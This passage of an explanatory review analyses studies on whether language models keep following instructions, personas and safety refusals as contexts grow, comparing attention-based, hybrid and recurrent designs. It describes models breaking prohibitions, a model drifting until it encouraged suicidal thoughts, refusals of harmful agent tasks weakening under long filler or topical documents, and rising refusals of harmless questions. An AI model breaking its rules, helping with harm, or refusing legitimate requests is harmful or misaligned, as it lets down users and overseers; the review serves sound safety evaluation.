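The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. For the 22 models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Kimi K2.6 reached 1.00, but at only one point. Neither the maker nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the result. In a September 2026 test of newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and practically zero for GPT-6 Astra.

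The drift usually appeared early. In a closer look at the first 1,500 steps of the main session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap by the first checkpoint, and it shrank slightly later. Compaction made little difference on average. The gap was also similar whether the model read the actual session, a shuffled version or an unrelated one. The change seems to come from the kind of text rather than the distance from the beginning.

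The early onset needs cautious interpretation because the models read only about 30,000 characters (roughly 7,500 tokens) at each point in the main tests, so a later point in the session didn't mean a longer context. Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with untruncated text and found the same flat pattern, although the uncertainty was fairly large.

The measured drift also depends on the grader and the sample size. For Claude Sonnet 5, five AI judges gave average gaps from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed even on the direction of the drift. They agreed more on which models drifted most. With five answers per condition, DeepSeek V3 seemed to become much more assistant-like after the real session, but with 125 it drifted the other way.

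A low starting score can also hide drift. Claude Opus 4.1 had a persona gap of only −0.05, but its score after filler was already down to 0.88 and had little room to fall. When it was asked for a single command with no introduction, its answers were seven to ten times as long after real sessions as after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much larger persona gap but smaller increases in length. A single drift score can therefore miss a change that would matter to a user.

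### Persona drift inside the model

Researchers can also look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three attention-based models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average when the model behaved normally. This gave a direction in activation space, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

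The researchers then measured how models moved along this axis during conversations. Coding and practical questions kept the models near their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its normal persona as a simulated user expressed distress, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis mitigated this. This result is stronger evidence of causation than the attention measurements, because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

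The coding result seems to conflict with the findings of Ding and colleagues, who observed drift during coding sessions. Session length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the drift they found often began within 25 steps. The two groups may have measured different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B back toward the assistant end of the axis, its activations moved as intended but its answers got slightly lower grades. A model can apparently express more preferences without losing the persona that the axis measures.

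Neither measure provides much evidence about whether the office assistant follows the email rule, because both concern a persona that training put into the weights, not an instruction in the context. The assistant could be polite and professional while sending the price list to a supplier.

### Gradual or sudden?

The average score in Li and colleagues' test declined gradually, which could happen even if the model stopped following the instruction suddenly in each conversation. Suppose that in each round, a model still following the instruction has a 10% chance of stopping for good. The average would fall smoothly, and after eight rounds the model would still be following the instruction in 43% of conversations.

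A small exploratory study of Llama-3.1-70B looked at individual conversations instead. It covered 26 dialogues, some with a ban on contractions such as "don't" and others with safety instructions. The model broke its instruction in 21 of them, and in 20 the change was abrupt, most often around turn 10. Activations after a break were also more similar to one another than activations from conversations where the model still complied.

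The study is too small to establish turn 10 as a general limit. It sampled activations only every five turns, and all 12 safety dialogues broke under adversarial prompts, so the timing may partly reflect when the user applied pressure. The study is still a good reason to record each conversation's result separately rather than only the average.

A sudden break wouldn't rule out gradual forgetting either. The email rule's trace in a recurrent state could shrink a little at every token and still control the assistant's behaviour until competing text outweighed it. The assistant would obey the rule all morning, then abruptly break it in the afternoon. To distinguish gradual from sudden forgetting, a tester would have to measure the trace as well as the behaviour.

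### Hybrid models drift too

Several of the models in these studies are hybrids, including Qwen3-Next and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. The Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers. The table compares the hybrids' grades in Ding and colleagues' main session with those of some attention-based models.

| Model | Design | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
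| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Hybrid | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Attention | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B | Attention | 2.27 | 1.87 | 0.40 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Hybrid | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Hybrid | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Attention | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |

The hybrids don't stand out as a group. The hybrid Qwen3-Next has a smaller gap than the attention-based Qwen3 235B, but it lost a larger share of its filler score (29% compared with 18%). The two models also differ in size and training, so neither measure shows which design is more stable.

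The debate results were also mixed. Ko and Geiping tested two kinds of hybrid, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. In all five pairings, Nemotron moved toward its partner more than its partner moved toward it. Qwen3.5 usually moved less than its partner, though it and Claude Haiku moved about equally.

Drift alone is therefore not evidence of recurrent forgetting. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted within eight rounds even though its attention layers kept a complete record of the system prompt. Imitation, role confusion and the subject of the conversation can all change behaviour without memory loss. If a hybrid model starts answering in English after an instruction to use French, a tester has to rule out these causes before attributing the switch to the recurrent state.

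But these tests could also miss recurrent forgetting. Most of the conversations were far shorter than the assistant's day of 100,000 tokens. And Ding and colleagues subtract the score after real text from the score after equally long filler, which removes any loss that length causes equally in both. For a recurrent model, it would be more informative to put a standing instruction in the context and track the filler score itself as the amount of filler increases. A falling score would then mean that the model was complying less, and neither imitation of a partner nor the effect of a real conversation on its persona could explain the fall. An attention-based model could show the same fall through dilution, so the tester would still need to compare the two designs.

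## Measuring whether prohibitions hold as the context grows

The email rule is a prohibition, an instruction never to do something, while most of the drift tests used requirements such as answering in French. A model can appear to follow a prohibition throughout a long context because nothing in that context prompted it to break the rule.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements in the same conversations. Two of the models were hybrids with recurrent layers, so this is about the closest published evidence on whether such layers make prohibitions fade.

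### Eight rules in a debugging session

In every trial, a user asks an AI agent to find out why a web application is having connection timeouts. At turn 2, the user tells the agent to read a policy file and acknowledge its rules. The agent then works through invented logs and settings, and from turn 6 it receives a stock message to continue. At a chosen turn, the user requests a detailed report on the incident. The main results come only from that report.

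The policy file contains three requirements and five prohibitions. Every response must begin with "STATUS:", end with "AUDIT-OK" in brackets and include an incident number. It must not contain bullet points, headings marked with #, code blocks, first-person pronouns or the word "however". A short program can check each rule by matching text. None of the rules is a safety instruction. Gamage chose arbitrary formatting rules partly so that safety training wouldn't affect the results.

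The request for a report came at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, with about 30 trials for each model at each depth. Gamage ran the full set both with and without descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Gamage also tested two models with descriptions of neutral monitoring tools instead. The study covers 12 models and 4,416 trials, but results for individual rules at each depth exist for only four models.

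The table shows the percentage of reports without bullet points in the version without extra tools.

| Model | Design | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Attention | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Hybrid | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
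| Qwen3.5 397B | Hybrid | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |

Mistral and Qwen included the incident number in every report at every depth. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay with depth while requirements persist.

### The same curve with and without recurrence

Gamage gives the models' exact names but not their architectures. Qwen3.5 397B belongs to the family that uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and the Nemotron model is the Mamba-2 hybrid from the persona tests. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 4 31B have no recurrent layers. The results don't separate the two hybrids from the two attention-based models. At turn 25, the hybrids ranked second and fourth of the four.

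One way to summarise a falling curve is by its half-life, the number of turns $h$ in which compliance halves:

$$p(t)=p_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the rates gives a half-life of about 11 turns for Mistral and 8 for Qwen. Both fitted curves stay within five percentage points of the data. With 30 trials per point, the difference between the two half-lives could be due to chance. Nemotron's rates dip and partly recover, and Gemma's never fall, so a half-life doesn't describe either model's rates.

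Mistral has no recurrent state, but its curve has nearly the same shape as Qwen's, so Qwen's half-life doesn't show that retention factors are at work. As in the persona tests, sudden breaks could also produce such curves if the chance of a break were about 8% per turn for Qwen and 6% for Mistral.

The similarity between the two curves doesn't rule out the recurrent layers as a cause of Qwen's failures either. Qwen could be losing the rule from its recurrent states while Mistral fails for some other reason.

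Nemotron followed its rules better overall as the conversation went on. Without the extra tools, the share of its reports that broke at least one of the eight rules fell from 90% at turn 5 to 40% at turn 25. The improvement came from the requirements. Nemotron included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25.

### Extra tools did more harm to the hybrids

The two designs seem to respond differently to the extra tool descriptions. The share of reports without bullet points, averaged over the six depths, changed as follows.

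| Model | Design | Without extra tools | With extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Attention | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Attention | 41% | 39% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Hybrid | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Hybrid | 31% | 8% |

Both hybrids lost at least 20 points, while neither attention-based model lost more than two. But decay in the recurrent state is probably not the reason. Gamage sent the tool descriptions in a separate field of the request, which chat software often inserts at the start of the prompt. If that happened here, the descriptions came before the policy file. Text that precedes a rule can't make the rule's trace decay or increase the distance between the rule and the report.

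The descriptions could still have interfered with the rule by filling the recurrent state with other content. They could also have had an effect unrelated to memory, such as making the reports more technical. Two models of each design are too few to distinguish these explanations. The share of reports with at least one violation also rose in non-hybrid models, by 7 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, an attention-based model, and by 13 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

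Llama and Gemini were also the models tested with neutral monitoring tools. Those tools' descriptions did less harm even though they were longer, at about 12,400 tokens compared with 9,600. Gamage estimates that the added length explains 38% of the effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama, and that the rest comes from the descriptions' content.

That seems inconsistent with another of Gamage's results, a regression in which token count predicts violations but turn count doesn't. The likely reason is that trials with extra tools had far more tokens (12,600 on average at turn 5, compared with 2,600 without them), so the apparent effect of length may be partly or wholly an effect of the tools themselves.

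### One rule in one conversation

Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. In their turn-25 reports without extra tools, Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron broke prohibitions 87 times, counting each rule at most once per report. Bullet points account for 62 of these violations, and code blocks in Mistral's reports account for another 14. The models almost never broke the other prohibitions.

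Their success is hard to interpret, because Gamage ran no trials without the rules. A model may rarely write "however" in an incident report anyway, so the word's absence doesn't show that the ban still has an effect. But bullet points are common in reports. The policy file allows numbered lists, but even dashes under one numbered item count as a violation. The bullet rule may be the only one of the five that regularly prohibited something a model would otherwise have done.

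Not all the requirements held either. Without extra tools, Qwen ended its report with "AUDIT-OK" only 23% to 47% of the time, with no clear trend. A length limit that cut off the reply would break only this rule, so a tester should check for truncated replies before blaming the model.

The statistics are also weaker evidence than they appear. Gamage ran every model at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. In the trials without extra tools, the script and the invented data were also the same every time. The 30 trials at each depth may therefore be near copies that differ only because of small numerical variations on the servers. Gamage reports a probability below $10^{-33}$ that Mistral's gap between requirements and prohibitions arose by chance, but that calculation treats the trials as independent, and it provides little evidence of how the model would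 behave in a different conversation.

The rules also came from a file that the agent read with a tool, not from the system prompt. Developers often train models to give text from tools less authority than the system prompt, so the same rules might hold better there. Reinserting the system prompt at every step, as Gamage suggests the server may have done, wouldn't explain Gemma's near-perfect record, because that prompt contained none of the eight rules.

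For practical use, Gamage proposes a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with the bullet rule falls below 50% in the trials with extra tools. Qwen's published limit of 7.1 turns can't come from those trials, because Qwen never obeyed the rule more than 13% of the time in them. Interpolating between 60% at turn 5 and 37% at turn 10 in the trials without extra tools gives 7.1. Nemotron's limit is listed as more than 25 turns, but with the extra tools Nemotron never obeyed the rule more than 43% of the time at any depth, so an operator who relied on that limit would be using a model that usually broke the rule from the start.

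Even the longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, roughly a third of the office assistant's day.

### A model's own replies as examples

By turn 25, the agent's context contains many of its own replies. If one of them uses bullet points, it is an example of breaking the rule against them. Gamage acknowledges that this could exaggerate the decline. The same effect could also explain why requirements last, since every reply that begins with "STATUS:" is an example of following that rule.

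Gamage doubts that imitation fully explains why the requirements held, because if it did, they should have held from turn 5 onward. But a model that copies its own successes would improve as those successes accumulate, and Nemotron's results look like that.

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested imitation directly by writing the model's earlier replies for it. They put an instruction in the first message, filled the conversation with ordinary questions and answers, and ended with a test question. In one version they left the answers unchanged. In the others they edited every answer to obey the instruction, or every answer to break it.

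In 50-turn conversations, Llama 3 70B followed its instruction 77.5% of the time when the earlier answers had obeyed it and 16.1% of the time when they had disobeyed it. Both kinds of conversation were about 4,800 tokens long and had the instruction in the same place, so neither distance nor dilution can explain the gap. Llama 3 70B uses only attention, so it still had direct access to the instruction.

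Robinette and colleagues repeated the test without stating the instruction, which shows how often models would have complied anyway. The table gives Llama 3 70B's compliance at 50 turns. The security and alignment rules are mostly prohibitions, such as never using a certain password or the word "hate". The style rules are requirements, such as starting each response with "Indeed".

| Earlier answers | Security and alignment, rule stated | Security and alignment, no rule | Style, rule stated | Style, no rule |
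|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68% | 63% | 28% | 3% |
| All obey | 68% | 61% | 88% | 58% |
| All disobey | 11% | 15% | 22% | 2% |

With unedited answers, the prohibitions were having hardly any effect by turn 50. Stating a security or alignment rule raised compliance by only 5 points, down from 13 after ten turns, while stating a style rule raised it by 25. Compliance with the prohibitions was 68%, but most of that had nothing to do with the instruction. A tester who looked only at compliance rates would conclude that the prohibitions hold much better than the style rules, which is the opposite of what Gamage found.

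The table also suggests why examples affect style rules and prohibitions differently. Answers that followed the style rules greatly improved compliance with them, because each one reinforced the requirement. Answers that followed the prohibitions helped no more than unedited answers, since ordinary text seldom contains the forbidden words anyway. Answers that broke the prohibitions cut compliance from 68% to 11%, so repeated violations can cancel a prohibition's effect.

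If the office assistant behaved like this, its first outside email would make the next one more likely. The average violation rate late in the day would then include both first violations and the later ones they caused, so recording when each conversation's first violation occurs is more informative. Gamage published the result of every reply, so someone could check whether trials without bullet points up to turn 20 also complied more often at turn 25. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because something else about a trial could explain its compliance both before and at turn 25.

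### Why longer tests can disagree

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations, with rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Switch language to Russian". In the simplest version, a simulated user gives one rule in the first message and then asks 50 questions. Another language model judges whether each reply follows the rule.

Across 11 models, the share of replies that followed the rule fell by an average of 26 percentage points between the first turn and the last. The drop was 4.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash, 10.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 54.5 for Gemma3-4B. The ten open-weight models are all attention-based, so their results are further evidence that compliance can fall substantially without recurrence. Most of the published example rules are requirements, which suggests that compliance with requirements can fade too.

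The software dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew the model's context window, so the rule may have been missing from some conversations. This could explain some of the 35.5-point fall in GPT-oss-120B, whose conversations averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length. It can't explain the larger fall in Gemma3-4B, whose conversations averaged 27,000 tokens, far below the limit.

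In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Each time, average compliance returned to about the level of the first turn, and then often fell faster than before. A long conversation evidently doesn't stop a model from following a new rule. This counts against the simplest form of dilution, in which a rule weakens because the whole text is long. The decline seems to depend on what happens after the user states the rule, which leaves distance, forgetting and imitation as possible causes. Imitation could also explain the faster decline after a replacement, because the context is then full of replies that followed a different rule.

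Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found no decline. They gave 14 models conversations of four to ten user turns with one to three formatting rules and scored only the final reply. The models satisfied about as many rules in the longest conversations as in the shortest. They also followed rules from the opening message as often as rules stated just before the end.

The shorter range probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because Mistral's compliance in Gamage's test fell from 73% to 53% between turns 5 and 10. Xu and colleagues also used earlier replies written in advance by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which had been given the same rules. The tested models therefore could not build on their own mistakes, and their context probably contained many examples of the rules being followed.

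The selection of tasks may have hidden a decline as well. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if the model that wrote the conversation could satisfy every rule in at least one of eight attempts at the final reply. If long conversations made some rules especially easy to forget, this filter would tend to remove those cases. The remaining rules were difficult even in short conversations, and models satisfied only 37.5% of them on average. Many failures probably came from rules that a model couldn't carry out, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, so forgetting those rules would make little difference to its score.

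Five of the 14 models are Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.6 hybrids, but the published results on length are averages over all the models, so they could hide a decline in the hybrids. Analyzing the hybrids separately would be an easy way to learn more, although ten turns may still be too few for forgetting to show.

The number of rules had a much clearer effect. Models passed 33% of tasks with one rule, 21% with two and 13% with three. The share of individual rules they followed stayed fairly flat, so the main difficulty was following several at once. Canaverde and colleagues found a similar problem over 50 turns. Compliance fell by 38 points when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 65 when the user added the second and third at ten-turn intervals. A model whose system prompt gains new rules during the day might therefore fail more often, even if its memory of each rule were unchanged.

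Longer reasoning before the answer also helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22% to 38%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the reasoning to plan its answer around the rules and check them. In a hybrid, restating a rule in the reasoning could also put a fresh trace of it into the recurrent states. Nobody has tested this, but because it is possible, a comparison between architectures should use the same reasoning setting for every model.

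### Reciting a rule and breaking it

These compliance rates don't show whether a model that breaks a rule can still state it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested this by continuing two copies of the conversation from each test point. In one copy, they asked the next question and checked whether the answer followed the rule. In the other, they asked the model to state its current instructions.

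Seven models were tested at turns 3 to 12. Average success hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. The models failed in 79 of 875 answers, and in 70 of those failures (88.6%) the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%).

This apparently strong evidence that models usually disobey rules rather than forget them would be weaker if the main test counted poor answers as failures even when they followed the rule. Zhu and Yuan describe a success as an answer that both follows the rule and properly answers the question. In a smaller check that scored the two parts separately, 17 of the 30 failed answers had followed the rule. If the main test counted failures in the same way, some of its 70 cases involved no disobedience.

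A further test, which excluded Gemini, used rules about numbers, formats and logical conditions in conversations of up to 50 turns. Overall compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. For the numerical rules at turn 50, the models stated the rule correctly every time but followed it in only 19 of 24 answers (79.2%). In all five failures, the rule required the model to count something in its own reply, such as words, and a model can miscount even when it remembers the rule.

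The email rule requires no counting, so it should be less prone to this kind of failure. But the assistant still has to identify the supplier as outside the company. If it gets that wrong, it could break the rule even though it has retained the rule and is applying it.

Recall probes can also make a model seem to have forgotten a rule it still follows. In the smaller check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed its rule in six of ten cases but stated it in only one. In one example, it obeyed a rule about ending with a word count but refused to state its active instructions when asked, which mechanical scoring would count as forgetting.

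This problem could easily arise with a system prompt, because models often treat its contents as confidential. A tester could instead ask whether the assistant may send the price list to a particular supplier, and ask the same about a colleague inside the company. The assistant can answer these questions without revealing its instructions, and its answers show whether it can apply the rule to the right people. As in Zhu and Yuan's test, the tester should ask them in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking them in the original would bring the rule back into recent text.

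## Measuring refusals of harmful requests in long contexts

A long context can change how often a model refuses, even though trained refusals don't depend on remembering an instruction. The model may misclassify the request, or its memory may reach a state unlike any that occurred in safety training. If the request came early, the model's memory may no longer contain it, so the model can't refuse it. A test of the email rule would miss all of these changes, so refusals need to be tested separately.

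*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) provides direct evidence that refusals come from the weights. When researchers copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training, the counterparts began to refuse harmful requests. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, rather than from the attention layers. This is mildly reassuring for hybrids, which usually keep their feed-forward layers when recurrent layers replace attention. But a feed-forward layer can act only on what the other layers pass to it, so refusing a request made much earlier in the context still depends on the model's memory of it.

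### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested refusals in long contexts with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that use simulated tools, such as a web search. The benchmark also has harmless tasks, which measure whether an agent can do this kind of work. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with detailed steps and a hint about which tool to call first, so that poor planning wouldn't obscure the effect of context length.

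The experiments used four kinds of filler: random tokens, unrelated fiction, factual text on the task's topic, and descriptions of other tasks. The filler came between the system prompt and the task or after the task. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task, as their number increased to 200,000 or the most that a model could handle.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
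|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

The paper's abstract gives Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section says it fell to half the original rate, which would be about 40%. Anyone relying on either figure would need to check it against the underlying data.

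The kind of filler mattered for GPT-4.1-nano, which completed most of the harmful tasks with fiction and least with descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance fell faster when the filler came after the task. In a recurrent model, the two positions would test different things. With filler after the task, the request itself has to survive in the recurrent state. With filler before it, the request is recent, and the question is whether a state full of other text disturbs the trained response. (The next section covers how to control for position.)

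These results show that, with the same filler, refusals can become more common in one model and less common in another. They can't show how recurrence affects refusals, because DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only attention and the makers of the other three models haven't published their designs.

### Lower harm scores and lost ability

AgentHarm's harm score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Leaving aside any work done before a refusal, it is roughly

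$$H\approx(1-r)\,c$$

where $r$ is the refusal rate and $c$ is the average share of the task that the agent completes when it doesn't refuse. The score falls if the agent refuses more often, but also if it gets worse at using tools.

GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and also lost ability. Its refusals rose from 5% to 40%, which would by itself multiply the harm score by 0.63. Its score on harmless tasks halved. If that is a fair guide to $c$, the two changes together multiply the harm score by 0.32, which fits the threefold fall that Hadeliya and colleagues measured. On this estimate, lost ability contributed more to the fall than refusals did. The estimate is rough because any refusals of harmless tasks also lower the harmless score. With 800,000 tokens of filler, the model refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse.

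Grok's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. If its ability had held up, a fall in refusals from 80% to 40% would have tripled its harm score, and a fall to 10% would have multiplied it by 4.5. Grok could do little damage once it could no longer finish tasks, but a later model with the same refusal pattern and better long-context skills could do a lot.

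A refusal may also have nothing to do with safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals had causes other than safety training, and they note that Grok may refuse even harmless tasks. The services they used to access the models may also have applied their own filters.

Harmless questions provide stronger evidence of this problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports how often models declined to answer a question that rested on a false assumption. Claude Haiku never declined at 2,000 tokens but declined 89.6% of the time at 128,000, and Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% by 512,000. All the models declined more often as the context grew. One of them, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, is probably a hybrid, since Qwen3.5-27B is one.

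Someone who tested only harmful requests could mistake such a rise in refusals for greater caution, so tests should also include harmless requests of the same form at every length. If a model refuses 90% of both kinds, its refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful.

Some agents refused only after calling at least one tool, so they had already done part of the harmful task. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok. Testers should record what the agent did before refusing, as well as its final answer.

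### Documents about the harmful topic

Random tokens rarely appear in real contexts. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used real documents instead. Each of its 1,543 test cases pairs a document, or several related ones, with a short request on the same topic that could lead to an unsafe answer. The contexts average 5,424 words. Sixteen models answered each request twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. An automated judge that agreed with human labels 92% of the time scored the answers.

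All the models were less safe with the document than without it, but the scoring exaggerates the difference because a model had to give two safe answers with the document and only one without it. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, the long-context rate would be the square of the short-context rate. The last column of the table gives this squared rate.

| Model | Safe without document | Safe with document | Expected from scoring alone |
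|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

The stricter scoring could explain all of Mixtral's fall but less than a third of Llama's. But a model's two answers to the same request probably tend to agree, so the scoring probably explains less than the last column suggests.

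Two smaller experiments separated the effect of the context's content from the effect of its length. In the first, Lu and colleagues paired 400 requests with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of the same length. The four models tested were least safe with the original document. The effect was larger for the two GPT-4o models than for the two Llama models.

In the second, they cut 200 long documents into paragraphs and built shorter contexts from the most relevant ones. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the context grew. Each longer context also contained more material about the harmful topic, so length alone may not explain the Llama result.

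The open-weight models in this study all use attention and became less safe within a few thousand words. If a hybrid model starts answering harmful requests after reading related documents, a tester can't attribute this to its recurrent layers without first showing that unrelated text of the same length has the same effect.

### How much influence a safety instruction has to lose

Operators often add a safety instruction to the system prompt to reinforce the refusals a model learned in training. If the instruction hardly affects the model in the first place, its fading would make little difference.

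In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much different system prompts change a model's internal computation. They gave 17 attention-based models 100 general questions with each of 20 system prompts, and compared each layer's activations with those from a run without a system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if its average similarity to that run fell below 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The average shares of layers changed in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters were as follows.

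| Kind of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject area | Be a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The difference between safety prompts and minimal prompts could be due to chance. Larger models showed the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%. Usama and Chang conclude that models process a safety instruction without deeply acting on it.

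I think this conclusion is too strong, because the questions were harmless. A persona affects every answer, but a rule against helping with hacking doesn't apply when the user asks for a poem. The researchers also found that telling a model it had no restrictions changed almost the same layers as telling it to refuse harmful requests. But they measured only how much each layer changed, not in which direction, so instructions with opposite effects could look alike. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of system prompt from any layer with at least 85% accuracy, so every layer contained information about the prompt.

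Safety instructions can greatly change how models respond to harmful requests. When Lu and colleagues added a safety prompt to the LongSafety test, GPT-4o's safe rate rose from 40.4% to 87.4%, and a stronger prompt raised it to 95.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 13.4% to 60.2% with the first prompt and to 84.4% with the stronger one. An effect this large could fade considerably over a long context, but these figures don't measure how much of it would remain after 100,000 tokens.

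The finding about harmless text could still matter for recurrent models. A persona that changes half the layers at every token could repeatedly leave new traces in the recurrent states. A safety rule that changes hardly anything while the model reads contracts would have fewer opportunities to do so, and might therefore depend more on its original trace. Usama and Chang tested no recurrent models, so this is only a conjecture, but it is another reason not to assume that a safety rule will last as long as a persona.

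### Refusals in hybrid models

A mostly recurrent model can still refuse harmful requests well. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models on five standard sets of harmful requests, including many written to get around safety training. The three safest were two attention-based GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a hybrid with Qwen's usual three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

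The ranking probably reflects training more than architecture. A second version, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, has the same base model and layers, yet it was clearly less safe. Li and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of architecture, because developers use different safety data and training methods. They also sent each request as a single message and didn't vary the length of the context, so the result doesn't show whether the model keeps refusing as the context grows.

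In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of context length on a hybrid model. They placed 100 explicit harmful requests inside text from books and ended each prompt with a neutral question that depended on the hidden request. The table shows the percentage of responses they counted as safe.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
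|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |

The perfect score is encouraging, but the test counts any response short of full compliance as safe, so a model that couldn't find the request would also score 100%. This is plausible, because when Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b handled 95% of them correctly without added text and 75% at 64,000 tokens. They report this check for three models, but not for Qwen3-Next.

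The same uncertainty affects a harder version of the test, in which no single passage stated the harmful aim and the model had to infer it. The average safe rate across the 15 models fell from 55% without added text to 42% at 64,000 tokens, but Qwen3-Next's rose from 44% to 60%. Qwen3-Next may have recognised the harm more often in long texts, or missed some of the information it needed to answer. Testing the same model on harmless requests as a control would help distinguish these explanations.

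### Refusals in purely recurrent models

Chat models without attention layers can also refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports how often several models of similar size gave unsafe answers to plain harmful requests.

| Model | Design | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | Recurrent | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention | 2.5% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 3.0% |
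| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 8.9% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Recurrent | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 26.5% |

The two Falcon models differ by more than ten percentage points, although both are Mamba models, and the two attention-based models differ by 24 points. As with Qwen3-Next, layer design seems to matter less than training.

The models also seem to represent harm in similar ways. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from Llama's activations, then rotated those activations to line up with Falcon-Mamba's. The classifier worked almost as well on Falcon-Mamba as one trained directly on that model's activations, even for a kind of harm missing from both classifiers' training data.

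Falcon-Mamba's step sizes, which control writing and decay in its memory, also carry information about whether a request is harmful. Harmful requests may therefore affect the model's memory differently from harmless ones. But holding the step sizes constant didn't change the model's refusals, so the refusals don't appear to depend on this signal.

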